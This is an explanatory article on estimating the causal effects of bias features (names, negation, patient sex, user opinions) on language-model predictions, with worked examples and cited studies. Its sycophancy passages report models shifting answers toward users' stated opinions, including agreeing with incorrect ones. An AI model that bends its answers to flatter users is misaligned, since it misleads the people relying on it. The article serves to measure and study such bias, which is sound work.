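# Average causal effects of bias features on language-model predictions, and their use in debiasing

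## Why a correlation with the answer does not measure a feature's influence

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every token that could come next, and adds one of them to the sequence. Repeating this step produces an answer. For models of the GPT type, Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality for Large Language Models*, write the step as

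P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = softmax(W · hₜ)

Here hₜ is the list of numbers the network has computed from the text so far, W is a table of weights set in training, and softmax converts raw scores into probabilities that sum to one. A *prompted model* is a language model whose weights no longer change, so a user can influence it only through the prompt. The same prompt yields the same probabilities each time, apart from small numerical noise, but the answer can vary because the software usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. A researcher therefore has to choose an outcome to measure, either the probability of a particular answer, such as "favourable", or its share among many sampled answers, which estimates the same probability and is often all that a commercial service makes available.

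A language model's answer can change with parts of the prompt that should matter less than they do, or not at all. A model that rates job applications may score the same CV differently under a different name. A user who mentions an opinion before asking a factual question may get an answer closer to that opinion. A model that marks essays may give the longer of two equally good ones the higher mark. Even capitalizing one letter can change the answer. Wu and colleagues report that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, described the stadium in Beijing when asked "what is the bird's nest?" and the structure that birds build when the "w" was capitalized.

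A property of this kind is a *bias feature* if its influence on the model's answer differs from what the task warrants. The *task signal* is the content that the correct answer depends on. Subtracting the model's average score on inputs without a feature from its average score on inputs with it measures a correlation, which can differ greatly from the feature's influence in size, and even in sign. Explaining why requires a definition of influence that does not rest on correlation.

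### Effects as differences between potential outcomes

The standard definition of a causal effect goes back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1923, and Donald Rubin brought it into general use from the 1970s. A feature T is either present (T = 1) or absent (T = 0) in an input i. The input has two *potential outcomes*: Yᵢ(1), the model's output if the feature is present, and Yᵢ(0), its output if the feature is absent and all else is the same. The *individual effect* is the difference, Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0).

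In medicine, nobody ever observes this difference for an individual patient. Cunningham's textbook chapter *Potential Outcomes and Randomization* gives the example of a man with a headache, who either takes the aspirin or does not. The outcome he did not get never exists, so it is missing in a stronger sense than lost data. With a prompted model, a researcher can run both versions of a text and compare the results, because the weights are the same on every run. But the researcher still needs the second version of the text. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), a study of models that score the quality of other models' responses, identifies this problem in datasets that hold only one version of each response. Somebody has to produce the other version, and may change more than intended.

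The condition "all else the same" is important in this definition because a text with a different label may also differ in other attributes. *The Confounder Trap* (2026), which concerns the effects of texts on readers, distinguishes the effect of changing one attribute of a text while the others stay fixed from the effect of assigning a document a different label. For example, reviews labeled "mentions the director" could well be longer and better written than the rest, so switching from one group to the other would also change length and writing quality.

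Individual effects differ from text to text, so researchers report averages. The *average treatment effect*, or ATE, is the mean over the whole population of inputs:

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

where E stands for the average. Two narrower averages are also in use. The effect on the treated (ATT) covers only inputs that have the feature, and the effect on the untreated (ATU) only those that lack it:

ATT = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

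ATU = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 0]

For a name in a text, the ATT compares texts that contain the name with the same texts after it is removed, and the ATU compares texts without the name with the same texts after it is inserted. If π is the share of inputs with the feature, then ATE = π · ATT + (1 − π) · ATU. Reber and colleagues see no general reason for the ATT and the ATU to agree, and advise choosing the one that fits the question. All three are averages, so an ATE of zero does not mean that a name is harmless. The name could raise half the scores by 0.10 and lower the other half by 0.10.

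How does the plain difference in means relate to the ATE? Cunningham derives an identity that splits it into three parts:

E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0] = ATE + {E[Y(0) | T = 1] − E[Y(0) | T = 0]} + (1 − π)(ATT − ATU)

The part in braces is *selection bias*, the gap that would exist between the two groups even if neither had the feature. The last part arises when the feature affects one group more strongly than the other. Cunningham illustrates the identity with ten fictional Covid patients and a perfect doctor who knows how long each would live with and without a ventilator, and ventilates only the five who would benefit. The ATT is then +4.4 years, the ATU −3.2 and the ATE +0.6. Yet the ventilated patients live 0.4 years less than the others (0.6 − 4.8 + 3.8 = −0.4), because they were much sicker to begin with. Comparing the two groups would therefore wrongly suggest that ventilation shortens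 life on average.

Random assignment removes both unwanted parts, apart from chance differences. It balances the potential outcomes across the two groups, which Ding stresses in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) is a stronger guarantee than balancing only the recorded characteristics. One of Ding's examples is a similar problem with human readers. For a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago and randomly assigned them Black-sounding or White-sounding names. The odds of a callback were about 1.55 times as high for the White-sounding names (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.93). Because chance alone decided which name each CV carried, this gap estimates an effect of the name and does not systematically reflect the quality of the CVs.

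### Causal graphs and adjustment

Most collections of text come without any such lottery. For these cases a second notation is useful, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced. P(Y = y | T = t) is the probability of an outcome among inputs that happen to have T = t. P(Y = y | do(T = t)) is its probability if someone set T to t in every input. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, notes that the second expression equals the probability that the potential outcome Y(t) takes the value y. The two notations therefore describe the same quantity, and one can write

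ATE = E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]

A *causal graph* has one node per variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. In the graph, do(T = t) deletes every arrow that points into T. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, use the example of ice cream sales and crime. Hot weather raises both, so they correlate, but closing every ice cream shop would remove the arrow from weather to sales without changing the crime rate.

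Temperature is a *confounder*, a common cause of the supposed cause and the outcome (T ← Z → Y). Mediators and colliders need different handling. A *mediator* lies on the path from cause to outcome (T → M → Y), as blood pressure does when a drug works by lowering it. When a prompted model writes out its reasoning before it answers, this chain of thought is a mediator between the prompt and the answer. A *collider* is a common effect of two variables (T → C ← Y). It creates no correlation between them unless someone selects or adjusts on it. Suppose a website features all reviews that name a famous director or are favourable, and no others. The featured reviews without the name are all favourable, so among featured reviews the name correlates with bad reviews, even if the two are unrelated across the whole site.

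*Back-door adjustment* deals with confounders. A set of variables Z qualifies if T affects none of them and if they block every path between T and Y that begins with an arrow into T. The effect then follows from data in which nobody intervened:

P(Y = y | do(T = t)) = Σ_z P(Y = y | T = t, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

Adjustment compares outcomes with and without the treatment within each group z, then averages over the groups, weighting each by its share of the whole population. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell apply this to 700 patients, half of whom took a drug. Of the patients who took it, 78% recovered, compared with 83% of those who did not. But most of those who took it were women, who recovered less often than men with or without the drug. The drug helped within each sex, and adjusting for sex gives recovery rates of 0.832 with the drug and 0.782 without it. The average effect is therefore +0.05, whereas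 the difference in the pooled data is −0.05.

Adjusting for more variables can make an estimate worse. Adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect being measured, and adjusting for a collider creates a spurious correlation. Telling which variable is which requires an assumption about what causes what, because the data alone cannot settle it. Pearl points out that a mediator correlates with both cause and outcome just as a confounder does, so no purely statistical test can tell them apart.

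### One hundred film reviews

In an invented example, a prompted model receives 100 film reviews and gives each a score, the probability that the review is favourable. Fifty of the reviews name a famous director, and 40 of those are favourable. Of the other 50, 10 are favourable. Unknown to the researcher, the model gives favourable reviews 0.80 and unfavourable ones 0.20, and adds 0.05 whenever the director's name appears.

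| | Reviews with the name | Score | Reviews without the name | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 40 | 0.85 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Unfavourable | 10 | 0.25 | 40 | 0.20 |
| Mean score | | 0.73 | | 0.32 |

The mean score is (40 × 0.85 + 10 × 0.25) / 50 = 0.73 for reviews with the name and (10 × 0.80 + 40 × 0.20) / 50 = 0.32 for reviews without it. Deleting the name from any review that contains it lowers the score by 0.05, and inserting it into any other review raises the score by the same amount, so the ATE, ATT and ATU are all 0.05. The means differ by 0.41, and a researcher who took that difference for the name's influence would wrongly conclude that a director's name can nearly turn a negative review into a positive one.

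The other 0.36 comes from differences in how favourable the reviews are. Removing the director's name from all 50 reviews that contain it lowers their mean score only to 0.68, because 40 of them are still favourable. The reviews without the name have a mean score of 0.32, and the remaining gap of 0.36 is the selection bias in Cunningham's identity. The third term is zero because the name changes the score by the same amount in both groups, so 0.41 = 0.05 + 0.36 + 0. The selection bias also equals the difference in the share of favourable reviews (0.80 − 0.20) times the difference that a favourable verdict makes to the score (0.80 − 0.20).

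In a plausible causal graph for this correlation, the director affects both whether the name appears in a review and the reviewer's verdict. Famous directors get named in reviews, and suppose they also make films that reviewers like. There is then a back-door path from the name to the director, then to the verdict and the score. Adjusting for the verdict blocks it. Half of all the reviews are favourable, so the formula gives 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.55 with the name and 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.50 without it, which recovers the effect of 0.05. Ding says the two calculations differ in their weights. Both use the same four scores, but the ATE weights them by the mix of favourable and unfavourable reviews overall, here half and half, while the difference in means uses 80 to 20 for one group and 20 to 80 for the other.

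Small changes to the example show why the raw difference in means is a poor measure of the name's effect. If the model ignored the name, the means would still differ by 0.36. If the name added 0.10 to unfavourable reviews and nothing to favourable ones, the ATE would again be 0.05, but the ATT would be 0.02, the ATU 0.08 and the difference in means 0.38. The difference can also be zero when the name does have an effect. If the first group had 30 favourable reviews and the second had 20, and the model subtracted 0.12 for the name, both groups would average 0.44.

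Reber and colleagues tested a case very like the name-blind one, using real film reviews and a small sentiment classifier whose scores should barely depend on review length. They drew samples of 9,374 reviews, increasing the share of long reviews that were positive from one sample to the next. The classifier stayed the same, but the difference in mean scores between long and short reviews grew as the correlation between length and sentiment increased. Estimates from reviews rewritten to a different length stayed near zero. On several leading reward models (models that score responses, for use in training other models), the difference in means gave much larger estimates than rewriting did for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. The true effects for these models are unknown, so this second result shows only that the choice of method matters in practice. The classifier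 experiment is better evidence that the difference in means is the method at fault.

The invented reviews are simpler than real texts because a single yes-or-no verdict accounts for everything the two groups do not share. Real texts also differ in length, tone, spelling and much else that no one has listed, and the same words that convey these properties also convey the feature under study. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, find significant bias in naive estimates for this reason. A researcher who has only the texts and the scores, and not the rule behind them, must therefore work out how to estimate the 0.05 and whether it should be zero. Measuring the model alone cannot answer the second question, which depends on what the name has to do with the correct answer.

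## When a feature's influence counts as bias

In the invented reviews, the director's name adds 0.05 to the score, though it should have no effect. The word "not" also changes scores, but a model that ignored it would misread "not good". Researchers have called both "spurious features" because each correlates with the answer in training data but isn't enough to determine it. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish the two by whether changing the feature can change the correct answer.

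### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

Most of their evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). For example, a premise that says a sum compounds over time contradicts the hypothesis that the sum "will not grow". Removing "not" from the hypothesis removes the contradiction.

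The causal graph has a node C, which could represent the writer, with an arrow to every word of the text. Each word may also have an arrow to the label. "Titanic" has no arrow to the label, but it can still correlate with favourable reviews through C, for example if a search engine returns mostly favourable reviews of famous films. "Not" can correlate with the label both directly and through C. Crowdworkers often wrote contradictions by negating the premise, which ties "not" to contradiction more closely than its meaning warrants.

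Two probabilities describe the arrow from word to label. Let T = 1 if the feature is present, and let L be the correct label, so that L(1) and L(0) are the labels a text deserves with and without the feature. For a label ℓ and a context c (the rest of the text), the *probability of necessity* (PN) and the *probability of sufficiency* (PS) are

PN = P(L(0) ≠ ℓ | T = 1, L = ℓ, c)

PS = P(L(1) = ℓ | T = 0, L ≠ ℓ, c)

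PN is the chance that a text with both the feature and the label would lose the label if the feature were replaced with another word that fits, such as "Ip Man" for "Titanic". PS is the chance that a text with neither would gain the label if it had the feature. Averaging over contexts gives one PN and one PS for each pair of feature and label.

The word "Titanic" in a film review has zero probability of necessity (PN) and zero probability of sufficiency (PS) for the review's sentiment, except in unusual cases such as a review that ranks a film level with *Titanic*. "Not" has a high PN for contradiction because removing it usually removes the contradiction, but a low PS because inserting it into an arbitrary premise-hypothesis pair seldom creates one. Word overlap between premise and hypothesis also has a high PN and a low PS for entailment. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The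 actor paid the doctor". Replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the hypothesis destroys the entailment, though replacing "the actor" with "an actor" does not. Overlap is not sufficient for entailment, because "The doctor paid the actor" uses only words from the premise but does not follow from it.

Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS. They concede that this makes almost every word spurious to some degree, since context can nearly always override it. They therefore use PN to separate irrelevant features, which have a low PN, from necessary ones, which have a high PN. To estimate PN, they had a language model fill in replacements in 20 random examples and relabelled the results themselves. They got 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for overlap and 0 for punctuation. With so few examples, the first two figures are rough, but both are far from zero.

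### Experiments with "!!" and word overlap

The experiments used classifiers that predate prompted models, mainly RoBERTa-large (2019), which the researchers trained on MNLI, a large collection of premise–hypothesis pairs. To create an irrelevant feature, they added "!!" to the end of the hypothesis in 25% of the examples and made sure 90% of these were neutral. They used word overlap as a necessary feature.

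Reliance on overlap was also hard to measure. On HANS, a test set in which every hypothesis repeats words from its premise, RoBERTa-large got 56.2% of the non-entailed pairs right, compared with 93.6% of non-entailed MNLI pairs with high overlap. The smaller BERT-base got 12.9% and 82.5%. HANS also contains passives and adverbs such as "probably" that are rare in MNLI, so the low scores on HANS reflect both reliance on overlap and unfamiliar grammar. This problem doesn't arise with an irrelevant feature, because a tester can change that feature alone and check that the model's answer stays the same. To test whether a model treats a necessary feature as sufficient, the tester has to hold the feature fixed and change something else.

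*Data balancing* removes training examples until the label no longer correlates with the feature. After balancing, Joshi and colleagues trained models on texts with the feature and tested them on texts without it, and vice versa. Which group a model had trained on made little difference for "!!" but a large difference for overlap. Models trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailed ones, even though overlap did not correlate with the label in their training data. The researchers think this is because the two groups require different knowledge. To label a high-overlap pair, a model may need to know only that a "whole" week is an "entire" week, while a low-overlap pair may require knowing that northern Canada is cold.

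They also tried to delete each feature from the model's internal representation by repeatedly removing the directions a simple classifier could use to detect it. Deleting "!!" barely reduced accuracy. Removing most of the overlap feature took about 300 rounds and sharply reduced accuracy on high-overlap pairs without entailment, because the model needed overlap in combination with other words.

Later models still have this problem to some extent. In *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models*, Sun, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, on a mixture of tasks that included 10,000 MNLI examples. The model scored 69.4% on all of HANS, including the entailed pairs, and 72.3% when they debiased the training data first.

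### The effect on the prediction and the effect on the label

These results suggest a general criterion. Let Y be the model's output, as before. The bias due to a feature is its effect on the prediction minus its effect on the label:

bias = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] − E[L(1) − L(0)]

Regrouping the terms gives

bias = E[Y(1) − L(1)] − E[Y(0) − L(0)]

which is the amount by which the feature changes the model's average error. A model that answers every version of every text correctly has no error to change, so its two effects are equal, whatever their size. A model that scores every review 0.10 too high makes an error, but the name has no part in it, and the subtraction cancels it.

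An irrelevant feature has no effect on the label, so the director's entire 0.05 effect on the prediction is bias. Setting the target effect to zero for a necessary feature would require the model to make mistakes.

**Negation.** Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy grammar of sentences such as "the pizza was delicious", in which a negated verb reverses the verdict. Suppose that, out of 100 such sentences, 56 say "was delicious", 6 "wasn't delicious", 24 "was disappointing" and 14 "wasn't disappointing". Negation then has these effects, with 1 for a favourable verdict and 0 for an unfavourable one:

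| Adjective | Sentences | Effect on the label | Effect on a model that ignores negation | Effect on a model that takes negation as unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "delicious" | 62 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| "disappointing" | 38 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | −0.24 | 0 | −0.62 |
| Bias | | | +0.24 | −0.38 |

Both models are biased, in opposite directions, and the one that ignores negation misreads every negated sentence. Averaging can also hide errors. With 50 sentences for each adjective, negation's average effect on the label would be zero, and so would the average bias of the model that ignores negation, although it would be just as wrong. For features that can change the label in either direction, researchers need to compare the effect on the label with the effect on the model's predictions within each context as well as overall.

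The effect of **a patient's sex** on the label varies from case to case. By the usual thresholds, a haemoglobin level of 12.5 g/dL counts as anaemia in a man but not in a woman, while a sprained ankle needs the same care in both. Researchers usually leave out the cases where sex matters. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, made no sex-swapped versions of 22 cases that involved pregnancy or complaints such as prostate or ovarian ones. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a list of sex-specific terms to remove cases before they swapped or deleted the patient's gender. The list includes "testosterone" and "ovarian cancer" but not "haemoglobin", so some cases where sex affects the label may remain. A test that keeps only cases where sex is expected to have no effect on the label also cannot detect a model that responds too little to sex where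 it does matter.

Gourabathina and colleagues also collected 7,356 judgements from physicians, some of them on the edited cases, which provide an independent check on the label. They repeated their analysis on cases where the edit did not change the physicians' majority recommendation. Averaged over two edits of gender and two of tone, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B, while it rose by 0.8 for the physicians. The selection of cases partly explains the physicians' stability but not the models' losses. The comparison is imperfect because two versions of a case can get the same yes-or-no recommendation without being clinically equivalent, and because physicians may also be biased.

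Asking a model whether a patient's sex matters does not settle the question, because the answer can depend on the persona the model is given. *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B judged the patient's gender relevant in none of the neurology cases when given a female persona, in a third when given a male persona, and in half when given neither. GPT-4.1 judged it relevant in 16.7% of the cases under all three conditions.

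A user's statement "I think the answer is B" has no effect on whether B is true, but it may be evidence that B is true. Suppose a model has no information about a yes-or-no question, and users who offer an opinion on such questions are right 70% of the time. The model should then raise its probability for the user's answer from 0.50 to 0.70. A model that raises it to 0.90 has a bias of +0.20, and one that stays at 0.50 has a bias of −0.20. The criterion works here only if the "label" is the answer that the text warrants, which can change when the fact does not. If the model can work out the answer without help, as in simple arithmetic, the warranted change is close to zero.

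*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a finding that models from seven families agreed with users' incorrect opinions 63.7% of the time on average. That rate includes errors the models would have made without seeing the user's opinion, so it doesn't measure how much the opinion changed their predictions. Subtracting those errors still wouldn't show how much of the change was reasonable.

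In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) try to separate out the reasonable part of a model's shift in response to a user's opinion. They asked models for probabilities on uncertain matters, such as how a negotiation would end, first with no opinion in the prompt, then with a named third party's opinion, and then with the same opinion attributed to the user. They measured changes in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). GPT-4o-mini moved by 0.40 in total, enough to take a probability from 50% to about 60%, but 0.32 of this also occurred with the third party, so by this measure most of its shift is a response to the opinion itself. Llama-3.2-3B hardly moved with the third party's opinion but moved by 0.62 between that and the user's, so nearly all of its shift is a response to whose opinion it is.

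The third-party control is a good idea, but it does not give the exact target. A user may know more about the subject than a stranger does, so some of the extra shift may be warranted. As Atwell and colleagues say, mentioning only one outside opinion may also hint at what the user thinks, so the shift measured in the control may already include some flattery.

### Labels that carry prejudice

The criterion assumes that the labels are right, but they are often disputed. If a developer used the callbacks in Bertrand and Mullainathan's CV experiment as labels, a model that favoured White-sounding names as much as the employers did would have zero bias by this criterion. Editing more pairs or estimating the effects more precisely would not help, because the error is in the choice of labels.

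The best reply is to set the target effect according to a norm. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) do this separately for each causal pathway. A court, regulator or developer first decides whether a protected attribute may influence the prediction along that pathway. Plečko and Bareinboim call this a question of "business necessity", after the legal doctrine. If the influence is allowed, the attribute's effect on the prediction along that pathway should equal its effect on the real outcome; otherwise, its effect on the prediction should be zero, even if it affects the outcome. *Mind the Gap* (2024) extends the rule from predicted scores to the decisions that institutions base on them.

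Their example is COMPAS, software that predicted reoffending in Broward County, Florida. The direct effect of race on recorded reoffending was indistinguishable from zero (−0.08 percentage points, ±2.59), but its direct effect on the predictions was 6 points (±2.96), which is bias under either rule. The pathway through earlier offences and charge severity accounted for a racial difference of 5.06 points in recorded reoffending and 7.73 points in the predictions. How much of the latter is bias depends on whether the court allows this pathway, which cannot be decided from the data. If the court allows it, the bias is the excess of 2.67 points. If the court forbids it, for instance because it believes that the records reflect unequal policing, the bias is the full 7.73 points.

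Equal treatment is also a norm, and many benchmarks adopt it without saying so. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences. They wrote 16,000 questions, half of which call for a distinction between groups. Some are factual, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. Others depend on values, such as whether an employer should try to recruit more of one group. Telling models to avoid bias usually made them worse at drawing the required distinctions. Some models correctly stated that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then withdrew the answer when told to be fair. This is bias under the criterion, because group membership has too small an effect on the prediction.

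More recent models still make this mistake. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, on the value-laden half of the benchmark. They think models can often recognise a relevant difference but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. Asking a model whether the case warrants a distinction before asking for its answer gave the best score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. That score counts only questions where a distinction is correct, so a model could raise it by drawing distinctions everywhere. Wang and colleagues had earlier seen this happen with prompts that encouraged attention to differences.

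People who reject the values behind such questions will also reject the targets, and measurement cannot settle that disagreement. Researchers can at least report their chosen target and list the feature's effects on the prediction and on the label separately. Readers who prefer a different target can then recalculate the bias.

### Zero effect and statistical independence

Some debiasing methods aim for independence instead of a zero effect. An answer is independent of a feature if its distribution is the same for texts with the feature and texts without it. Researchers can check this using a set of texts and answers, without editing the texts, which explains much of its appeal.

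In the invented reviews, a model that ignores the director's name still gives the two groups average scores that differ by 0.36. To equalize the averages while separating good reviews from bad as clearly as before, the model would have to subtract 0.36 from the score of every review that names the director. Enforcing independence would thus introduce a large bias into a model that had none.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) show in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that when a model's answer never changes with the feature, the form of independence to expect depends on the causal graph. If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer's verdict shapes the review, the answers should be independent of the feature among texts with the same label. The name-blind model meets this condition because it gives 0.80 to every favourable review and 0.20 to every unfavourable one.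 If the text causes the label, as with readers' helpfulness votes on reviews, and a common cause links the feature and the label, the answers should be independent of the feature across all texts. The two conditions are generally incompatible, so a developer who assumes the wrong graph will enforce the wrong condition.

A feature can also affect the verdict while being statistically independent of it. In the 100 pizza sentences, 14 of the 20 with a negation are favourable, as are 56 of the 80 without one. Both shares are 70%, so negation on its own does not predict the verdict. Yet adding or removing it reverses every verdict, and its average effect is −0.24.

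Sun and colleagues class "not" as a feature that predicts sentiment without causing it, and they rewrite training data until each label is equally common among texts that contain the word. In one example, they add a negation to a favourable sentence by changing "remembering" to "cannot forget". The sentence stays favourable because the verb changes too, so the pair does not show that "not" has no effect. Balancing the data may still help because it gives a model more practice with unusual combinations, and their scores on HANS rose. But a model that learned from such data to ignore "not" would misjudge sentences in which the word does change the sentiment.

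Every answer can depend on a feature even when the feature's average effect is zero and the answer is statistically independent of it. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) give an example with two fair coins, one for the feature and one for everything else. The answer is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. It is 1 half the time whether or not the feature is present, so the average effect is zero, but switching the feature flips every answer. They prove that no set of independence conditions bounds how often a yes-or-no answer would stay the same if the feature changed.

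## What must hold for an estimate to be causal

To learn how a model's answers depend on a feature, a researcher has to change the feature and compare the answers. With a prompted model, this is an experiment with four parts to specify. The *unit* is a prompt, such as a film review together with the instruction to rate it. The *treatment* is an edit to the prompt, such as inserting a director's name. The *outcome* is what the researcher records, which may be the probability of an answer, its log-odds, a score the model writes, or a single sampled answer. The *population* is the set of prompts over which the researcher averages the edit's effect.

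The conclusion can depend on whether the outcome is measured as a probability or in log-odds. Shifts from 0.50 to 0.55 and from 0.90 to 0.95 are equally large as probabilities, but in log-odds the first is 0.20 and the second 0.75. Probabilities are suited to estimating how many applicants a model would reject, and log-odds to estimating how much weight it gives to a piece of evidence.

### Where confounding can arise

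Three things determine a prompted model's answer: the prompt, the weights, and the random numbers that the software uses to draw tokens. A confounder would have to affect both the prompt and the answer. The weights affect the answer, but they are the same on every run, and a constant cannot make two things correlate. The random numbers do vary, but they do not depend on which prompt the experimenter has chosen. No back-door path therefore connects the prompt to the answer, and

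P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = P(Y = y | X = x)

where X is the whole prompt. Some debiasing methods assume a confounder here all the same, a claim that the section on front-door adjustment examines.

The argument fails if the model's weights change during the experiment. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that researchers may unknowingly compare two versions of a model as if they were one. If a researcher runs all the original texts in March and all the edited ones in April, and the provider updates the model in between, the date affects both which text the model receives and how it answers. Running the original and edited versions of each text close together, in random order, avoids this.

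The equation also concerns whole prompts, while the researcher usually wants the effect of one feature. In collected texts, a feature tends to occur with others, as the director's name did with favourable verdicts. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) gives a real example with human readers. Polite complaints about financial companies were 3.8 percentage points less likely than other complaints to get a response within 15 days. Adjusting for the rest of the text reversed the sign of the estimate, to a 20-point increase, though the true effect is unknown.

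Confounding in the training corpus may explain why a model responds to a pronoun, but it does not bias a measurement of that response, because the model is already trained and the experimenter alone chooses the pronoun. As an example of such confounding, Wu and colleagues report that Llama 3 took "he" to mean the physician in "The physician hired the secretary because he is highly recommended", although "he" more plausibly refers to the secretary. They attribute this to the association between pronouns and occupations.

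In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) use "confounding" for another problem. They used models to simulate shoppers and estimate demand for 40 products, and found that changing the treatment in the prompt also changed what the models inferred about details the prompt left open. For instance, a model might infer from a higher price that the product is better. This inference is a confounder when the goal is to predict how real shoppers react to a price change alone, but it is a mediator when the goal is to estimate the effect of the prompt edit on the model's answer, so its influence is part of that effect.

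### Five assumptions

Choosing the prompt rules out confounding of the prompt as a whole. A causal claim about a single feature needs five more assumptions.

**The treatment is well defined.** "Changing the patient's gender" could mean swapping the pronouns or writing "patient gender: female", and the two edits could have different effects. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) argues that every such edit is a compound treatment, because it combines the intended change with the words used to express it. A researcher can specify the exact wording, show that several wordings give the same result, or report an average over a listed set of wordings.

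**The edit makes no off-target change.** Let U stand for everything else in the text that affects the answer, and U′ for its state after the edit. The measured difference is then

Y(1, U′) − Y(0, U) = [Y(1, U′) − Y(0, U′)] + [Y(0, U′) − Y(0, U)]

Only the first bracket is an effect of the feature. If inserting the director's name always makes the sentence more polished, and polish adds 0.03 to the score, the measured effect is 0.08 instead of 0.05, however many pairs the researcher collects. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a flaw of this kind in an earlier version of its audit of medical agents, where the descriptions of patients with limited English also differed in form. The audit now gives every description the same fields and the same number of words. Having a model write both texts from scratch doesn't prevent the problem. *Causal Inference with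 Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2024) points out that a model told to give a politician a military background may also change other details that tend to accompany one in real biographies. Researchers can correct some off-target changes afterwards, as a later section explains.

**There is overlap.** Every text could have occurred both with and without the feature:

0 < P(T = 1 | U = u) < 1 for every u

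Editing supplies both versions of a text, but for some texts only one version makes sense. A clinic would not see a difficult pregnancy in a male patient, and a review that discusses only the director cannot be rewritten without mentioning the director. Leaving such texts out is reasonable, but the estimate then applies only to the remaining texts.

**The answer to one prompt must not depend on other prompts.** If a researcher sends both versions of a review in the same chat, the first rating is part of the input for the second, and the model may repeat it. A memory feature that passes notes from one chat to the next creates the same problem. Imai and Nakamura advise against using models with memory and against batching, in which a computer processes several prompts together. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite evidence that the make-up of a batch changes the order in which the computer adds numbers,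 and therefore the rounding, which can alter an answer. Steps within a single run may depend on each other. If a medical agent orders a different test because of the patient's sex, and the result changes its prescription, the test is a mediator and the change in prescription is part of the effect.

**The population matches the model's use.** In the film-review variant where the name adds 0.10 to the prediction for unfavourable reviews and nothing for favourable ones, the ATE is 0.05 if half the reviews are unfavourable but only 0.01 if one in ten is. A test set full of borderline cases can therefore overstate the effect in ordinary use, and one full of easy cases can understate it. The model's settings and any standing instructions in the prompt also have to match those in ordinary use.

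### Overlap in collected text

Overlap is hardest to achieve when a researcher has texts and outcomes but cannot get outcomes for edited versions. Back-door adjustment then requires reviews with and without the director's name that agree on every confounder. Nobody knows in advance which properties of a text are confounders, but adjusting for the whole text to be safe makes overlap impossible, because the text includes the name. Reviews with exactly the same words either all contain the name or all lack it, so the probability of the feature given the text is always 0 or 1, and no review with the name has a matching review without it.

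Adjusting for a summary of the text can fail if the summary is too detailed or not detailed enough. Feldman and colleagues describe this trade-off for embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. A detailed embedding predicts the feature perfectly, which violates overlap, while a crude one leaves out confounders.

Gui and Veitch call the violation "apparent" because adjustment needs only the parts of the text that could confound. In a polite email, "please" may reflect nothing but politeness, whereas the topic may affect both how politely people write and how fast they get a reply. The researcher can ignore "please" and adjust for the topic. Since nobody can sort a text into such parts by hand, Gui and Veitch do it indirectly:

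1. They train a language model to predict the outcome from the text, once as if the text were polite and once as if it were not. Each text X thus gets two predictions, Q(1, X) and Q(0, X).
2. They estimate the probability that a text is polite, called its *propensity score*, from these two numbers alone.
3. They combine the predictions and propensity scores in an estimator that tolerates moderate errors in both.

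The two predictions keep the information that matters for the outcome and drop much of what only indicates politeness. The resulting estimate is the average direct effect of politeness among the polite texts, holding fixed the parts of the text that also depend on other things. In simulations where Gui and Veitch knew the true effect, their nominal 95% intervals contained it in only 57% to 87% of runs, depending on the setting. Intervals from the simpler method they used for comparison almost never contained it.

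Imai and Nakamura start from the numbers that an open-weight language model computes internally when it writes or repeats a text. These numbers determine the text, so adjusting for all of them would again violate overlap. Imai and Nakamura therefore train a network to compress the numbers into a smaller set that predicts the outcome, and estimate propensity scores only afterwards. Gui and Veitch's network also learns to predict the feature during training, and Imai and Nakamura argue that this brings the overlap problem back.

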